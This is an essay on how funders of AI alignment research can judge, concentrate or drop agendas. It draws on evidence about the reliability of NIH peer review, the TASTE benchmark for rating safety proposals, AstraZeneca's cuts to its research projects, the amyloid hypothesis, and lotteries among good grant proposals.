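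In 2026 Irving and others from the institute started Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. In its launch post, Resolution presents debate as one of several bets, all of which could fail. It hopes to prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low as training and data increase. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one. Debate could also be safe in theory because honest arguing is the best strategy, but useless in practice because ordinary training never leads models to that strategy. Resolution therefore wants people who study learning to work with those who study debate.

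It also wants to be able to report failure. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* gives the example of a proof that one family of algorithms works while another runs into a particular obstacle, which would help companies decide what to abandon. With such a result, a lab could close a program because of evidence about the idea, as labs have rarely done so far.

Independence has disadvantages that Irving didn't face at OpenAI in 2018. An outside group may have to spend heavily on security before a company will share its unreleased models, and the company may still refuse. Resolution accepts these disadvantages partly because it wants to be free to say so loudly if it finds only obstacles. It also thinks that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, though this view helps it recruit as a new organization.

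Each move also takes people from somewhere else. At least three of Resolution's founders came from the British institute's alignment team, and more of their colleagues are following. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, and admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could start other organizations. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. If it closed in five years, its senior staff could probably continue working on debate at another employer, but there would be few younger researchers to join them unless universities and fellowships had trained some by then.

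## How well can anyone tell which program to drop?

Concentrating on one agenda makes sense only if funders can recognise the best one in advance, and closing a program is safe only if they can tell whether it is hopeless or just slow. Nobody has tested whether funders can make these judgements about alignment agendas, because nobody can yet observe which agendas will keep a very capable system safe. The closest evidence comes from medical research, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has scored grant applications for decades and researchers have later compared the scores with results.

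### Do review scores predict results?

An NIH panel ranks each application against others it has reviewed and gives it a percentile score, where 0 is best. Two economists compared the scores of 137,215 grants from 1980 to 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, received roughly 15% fewer citations. The difference remained among applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions, so reviewers seem to have noticed something in the proposals that was not in a CV.

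But results vary so much that a 15% difference is hard to use. The average grant earned 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, while the standard deviation was 574.

Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these grants, the score explained about 1% of the variation in output. If a funder could support 50 of 100 such proposals, choosing by score would pick about 29 of the 50 that would earn the most citations, compared with 25 if it chose at random. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

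Scores worked better at the very top. The economists found that the best-scored grants produced far more of the papers that later became the most-cited 0.1%. Fang and colleagues also found more citations for grants with scores of 2 or better, but no such advantage for scores of 3 or worse. Reviewers can apparently recognise a few outstanding proposals, but they can't rank the many good ones below them. Both analyses cover only funded grants, so we can't tell from them how many excellent proposals the panels rejected.

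### Why reviewers disagree about the same proposal

Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). Pier explained that each reviewer was consistent, but they differed on how much a given number of weaknesses should lower a score (*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, University of Wisconsin–Madison).

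It seems odd that scores could predict anything if reviewers don't agree on them. Part of the answer is that the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so they were all good. Researchers measure agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between proposals}}{\text{variance between proposals} + \text{variance from everything else}}$$

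Suppose the two variances are equal across all applications, so reliability is 0.5. If quality follows a bell curve and we keep only the best fifth, the variance in quality among them falls by about 78%. Reliability then drops to 0.18, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed this with real reviews. Reliability was above 0.6 across the full range of applications, but the estimate could easily be zero when only the best ones were included. Pier and colleagues also had a small sample of 25 grants, and their estimate of zero was compatible with a true value of up to 0.14. A signal that weak can be missed in a sample of that size but detected in one of 137,215 grants.

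The economists also used final scores, which panels give after discussion, whereas Pier and colleagues studied the reviewers' individual ratings. Discussion makes a panel look more certain than it should. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement within panels rose from 0.08 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero. A panel's unanimity is therefore weak evidence that another panel would have made the same choice.

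Restricted range can't explain all of the disagreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used 48 proposals, half of which the NIH had turned down at first. With 412 reviewers, each proposal got about 26 reviews. They estimated that the average of three reviewers, the usual number, has a reliability of 0.2. If one reviewer's reliability is $r$, the reliability of an average of $n$ reviewers is

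$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

A value of 0.2 for three reviewers implies about 0.08 for one, and reaching 0.5 takes twelve. It takes 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5 when they judge a proposal's significance, which is probably the criterion closest to the question of which agenda matters most. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because publications and earlier grants are easy to count. A funder who relies on the opinions reviewers share may therefore reward reputation.

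Reviewers at other funders also disagree with one another. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) and found single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29. They estimated that reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who habitually differed from the others, so replacing or retraining them would do little to reduce it. Experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

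An alignment funder would struggle to find twelve reviewers for each proposal. If the commenter on Braun's post is right that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate ambitious work, one proposal could occupy a large share of them, and many would have a stake in the result.

Averaging the reviews also puts unusual agendas at a disadvantage. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so funders who rank by average score are less likely to support them. A proposal that gets 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 ranks below one that gets 7, 7 and 7. If two reviewers think an agenda could be very important and the third thinks its main assumption is false, a small experiment to test that assumption may be more useful than another round of scores.

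Reviewers may be better at spotting weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap would appear even if reviewers chose at random. If each picked a fifth of proposals that way, a second reviewer would agree with 80% of the first one's rejections and 20% of the acceptances. The reported figures are a little higher, so they give some support to using reviewers to remove bad proposals, and less to using them to find the best.

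### What TASTE measures

The most direct evidence about judging alignment research comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can choose between safety proposals as experienced researchers do. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

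Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion didn't raise the overall figure, but it seems to have helped people learn which of their opinions to trust. When a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion, others who had not taken part agreed 68% of the time. Researchers were that confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

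For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The other models, the lowest of which scored about 41%, were within the range that guessing could produce on 92 pairs, roughly 40 to 60%, so small differences between models mean little. Some models changed their answers when the proposals appeared in a different order, and many gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them.

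The 77% figure measures how often researchers agree about the clearest cases, not the chance that an expert picks the better research. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. Ten researchers who share a mistaken assumption could agree perfectly, much as most interpretability researchers agreed in 2023 that single neurons were unreadable.

The proposals were also much smaller than an agenda. The model started from human-written proposals for four-month projects by one or two people, in areas such as AI control and scalable oversight. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the resources were enough for a considered opinion. A funder deciding whether to close a ten-person program would spend longer, but on a harder question.

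More time would help with some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues analyzed the recorded discussions and attributed 37% of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or ignorance of earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about how AI will behave or different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Careful reading won't settle those, but experiments may settle some of the disputes about AI behavior.

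*TastyBench* scores models on how well they predict the speed at which papers gain citations, which is an observed outcome. Frontier models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citation speed may be a flawed proxy for research quality. In a 2025 survey, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. These ratings are closer to what a funder has to decide, but they are still opinions, and an area's average can be the same whether specialists agree or are split.

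### Revived programs are the ones people remember

The revivals of neural networks, molten-salt reactors and GLP-1 drugs make dropping a program look dangerous, partly because most programs that deserved to end are forgotten. Polywater, a supposed new form of water that attracted hundreds of papers in the 1960s and early 1970s, is one that people still remember. It turned out to be ordinary water with impurities, so keeping a maintenance team on it would have wasted money.

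Research on delayed recognition has a similar bias. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues searched 22 million papers for ones that attracted little attention for years and then became popular. If a paper gets $c_t$ citations in year $t$ after publication and peaks in year $m$, its score is

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{m} \frac{\frac{c_m - c_0}{m}\,t + c_0 - c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)}$$

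The numerator compares the paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak. A paper whose citations rise steadily along that line scores 0. One that gets no citations until 50 years after publication, when it gets 100, scores 2,450.

Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between these papers and ordinary ones, so late recognition is a matter of degree, not a rare exception. Many of the most extreme cases became useful in another field. For example, a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide drew far more attention after physicists isolated graphene in 2004. This fits the earlier advice to watch for outside changes that might make a dropped program useful.

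However, the search can't show how likely a neglected paper is to become important. It gives high scores only to papers that eventually attracted attention, and nobody knows how many of the rest deserved it. Keeping a forgotten paper in a library also costs almost nothing, while keeping an idle team means paying salaries. The study supports publishing results and storing records more than it supports keeping every program running.

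Funders could collect better evidence themselves. If a funder recorded every program it closed, why it closed it, and how likely it thought it was to want the program back, it could later count how often it had been wrong. After twenty closures, it could roughly estimate $q$, which determines how much a maintenance team is worth.

### AstraZeneca's case for cutting

The drug company AstraZeneca is probably the best-known example of an organization that cut its research and did better. Its success rate between 2005 and 2010 was below the industry average, and in 2011 it began to choose projects more strictly. Staff had to show that they had the right biological target, that they knew which patients would benefit, and that the drug reached the right tissue, was safe enough, and could sell. The company also encouraged staff to look for reasons to stop a project.

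Morgan and colleagues (2018) report in *Impact of a Five-dimensional Framework on R&D Productivity at AstraZeneca* that the share of drug candidates that made it through the last stage of trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. If AstraZeneca had cut projects at random, the rate should have stayed around 4%, so the improvement suggests that its staff could tell good projects from bad ones or could improve the ones they kept.

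AstraZeneca's improvement has other possible explanations. The company started from an unusually bad period, so some improvement was likely even without a new policy. Drug development is slow, and many of the drugs that finished trials by 2016 must have begun before the reform. Methods for choosing targets and patients were also improving across the industry. Morgan and colleagues worked for AstraZeneca and had no comparison company that kept its old approach.

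A change in the mix of projects could also have had a large effect. In 2012 AstraZeneca replaced much of its neuroscience research, a field where drugs often fail, with a small team that worked through outside partners. Suppose a company has 80 projects in a hard field, each with a 2% chance of success, and 20 in an easier field, each with a 12% chance. Its overall success rate is 4%. If it drops the hard projects, the rate triples to 12%, but the expected number of successful drugs falls from 4 to 2.4.

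A success rate also leaves out the projects a company dropped. Pfizer's decision to abandon GLP-1 drugs would not have lowered its success rate, because the drugs succeeded elsewhere. To judge AstraZeneca's cuts fully, one would have to know what happened to the dropped projects and how much good the freed money did.

Even so, I think some of the improvement was real. The company asked specific questions that experiments could answer, and it could check its criteria against how its earlier drugs had fared. Alignment funders can ask similar questions, such as what result would show that an agenda's main assumption is false. But they can't yet test their criteria against past outcomes, because no alignment agenda has a record of success or failure on the systems that matter. Results on a proxy task may be the nearest substitute, as long as the task tracks the real goal.

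### The amyloid hypothesis and the danger of one favourite

Alzheimer's research is the usual example of the danger of concentrating on one idea. Since the early 1990s the leading theory has been the amyloid hypothesis, that a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta sets off the disease. Many drugs aimed at amyloid failed to help patients. In a 2019 investigation for STAT, Sharon Begley reported that researchers with other theories had struggled for years to get grants, publish in leading journals or attract investors, because supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had so much influence over all three.

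Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis have a good reply. In *The Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease at 25 Years* (2016), Dennis Selkoe and John Hardy pointed out that mutations that increase amyloid-beta, or produce a stickier form of it, cause Alzheimer's early in life, while a rare mutation that reduces it protects people from the disease. They also argued that many of the failed trials had used poor drugs or treated patients too late, so the failures were better evidence of flawed trials than of a flawed hypothesis.

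Later trials partly supported them. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, van Dyck and colleagues (2023) gave 1,795 people either an antibody that removes amyloid or a placebo. After 18 months, those on the antibody had declined 27% less, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Critics doubt that patients would notice such a small benefit, but a funder who had closed every amyloid program after the first failures would have missed it.

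Begley's critics could be right that amyloid got too much of the money even if Selkoe and Hardy are right about the biology. Amyloid could play a real part in the disease, and a fifteenth amyloid program could still have been worth less than a second program on inflammation or tau, another protein that builds up in patients' brains. The critics, like the researchers who did not get grants, have an interest in the answer, and nobody can rerun the last thirty years with the money divided differently.

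The case also shows how a favoured theory can distort the evidence about its rivals. Few people test neglected theories, so those theories have few results, and reviewers can cite the lack of results as a reason not to fund them. A funder who compares agendas by their results should divide those results by the effort that went into each agenda.

### How much should a funder trust its favourite?

The example with a budget of ten units can show how weak judgement affects the favourite's share. As before, the better agenda can reach a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.3, and they succeed or fail independently, but here the funder might have ranked them the wrong way round.

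| Chance that the ranking is right | Best share for the favourite | Chance of success with that split | Chance of success if the favourite gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 units | 51% | 46% |
| 77% | 5.9 units | 50% | 42% |
| 60% | 5.3 units | 49% | 39% |
| 50% | 5.0 units | 49% | 37% |

Humans score 77% on TASTE and the best model scores 60%, but nobody knows how often either would rank whole agendas correctly. Poor judgement loses a funder very little if the budget is split, but much more if it all goes to the favourite.

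Weak judgement can also justify opening a rival program, despite the resources that takes. If opening it uses up three units, a funder who is sure of the ranking should still concentrate on one program. But if the ranking has only a 60% chance of being right, opening the rival gives 42% and concentrating gives 39%. The two options are almost equal when the ranking has a 77% chance of being right.

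A rival agenda that almost certainly can't succeed should still get no funding. The example assumes that both agendas are good, and the evidence on peer review suggests that experts are better at recognising serious flaws than at ranking good proposals. The weakness of expert judgement matters most when experts have found no serious flaws in several agendas and the favourite is only slightly ahead.

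### Lotteries among good proposals

If reviewers can identify bad proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder can ask them only to screen. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them at random or according to its own priorities. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and co-authors also recommend a lottery after weaker proposals are removed. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, and Krakovna raised the idea for AI safety in 2017.

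If reviewers would pick 29 of the best 50 proposals and a lottery would pick 25, using the lottery lowers quality only slightly. It also saves reviewers' time, which is especially scarce in alignment. And because chance decides which of the good proposals get money, a funder can compare the winners with the losers a few years later and learn how much its grants achieved.

A pure lottery would waste what reviewers know about the very best proposals. A funder could instead pay for the few that reviewers are strongly confident about, reject those with clear flaws, and draw lots for the rest. It would also have to stop applicants from submitting several versions of one idea to improve their odds.

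Lotteries suit small new grants much better than decisions about programs already running. An unlucky draw at renewal would break up a trained team for no reason, and the funder might later have to pay to rebuild it. Lotteries also work poorly for dividing a large budget among five agendas, because one draw could send most of the money to a single agenda and leave the others without a team. In that case, giving each good agenda enough to keep working is a cheaper way to protect against the funder's poor judgement.
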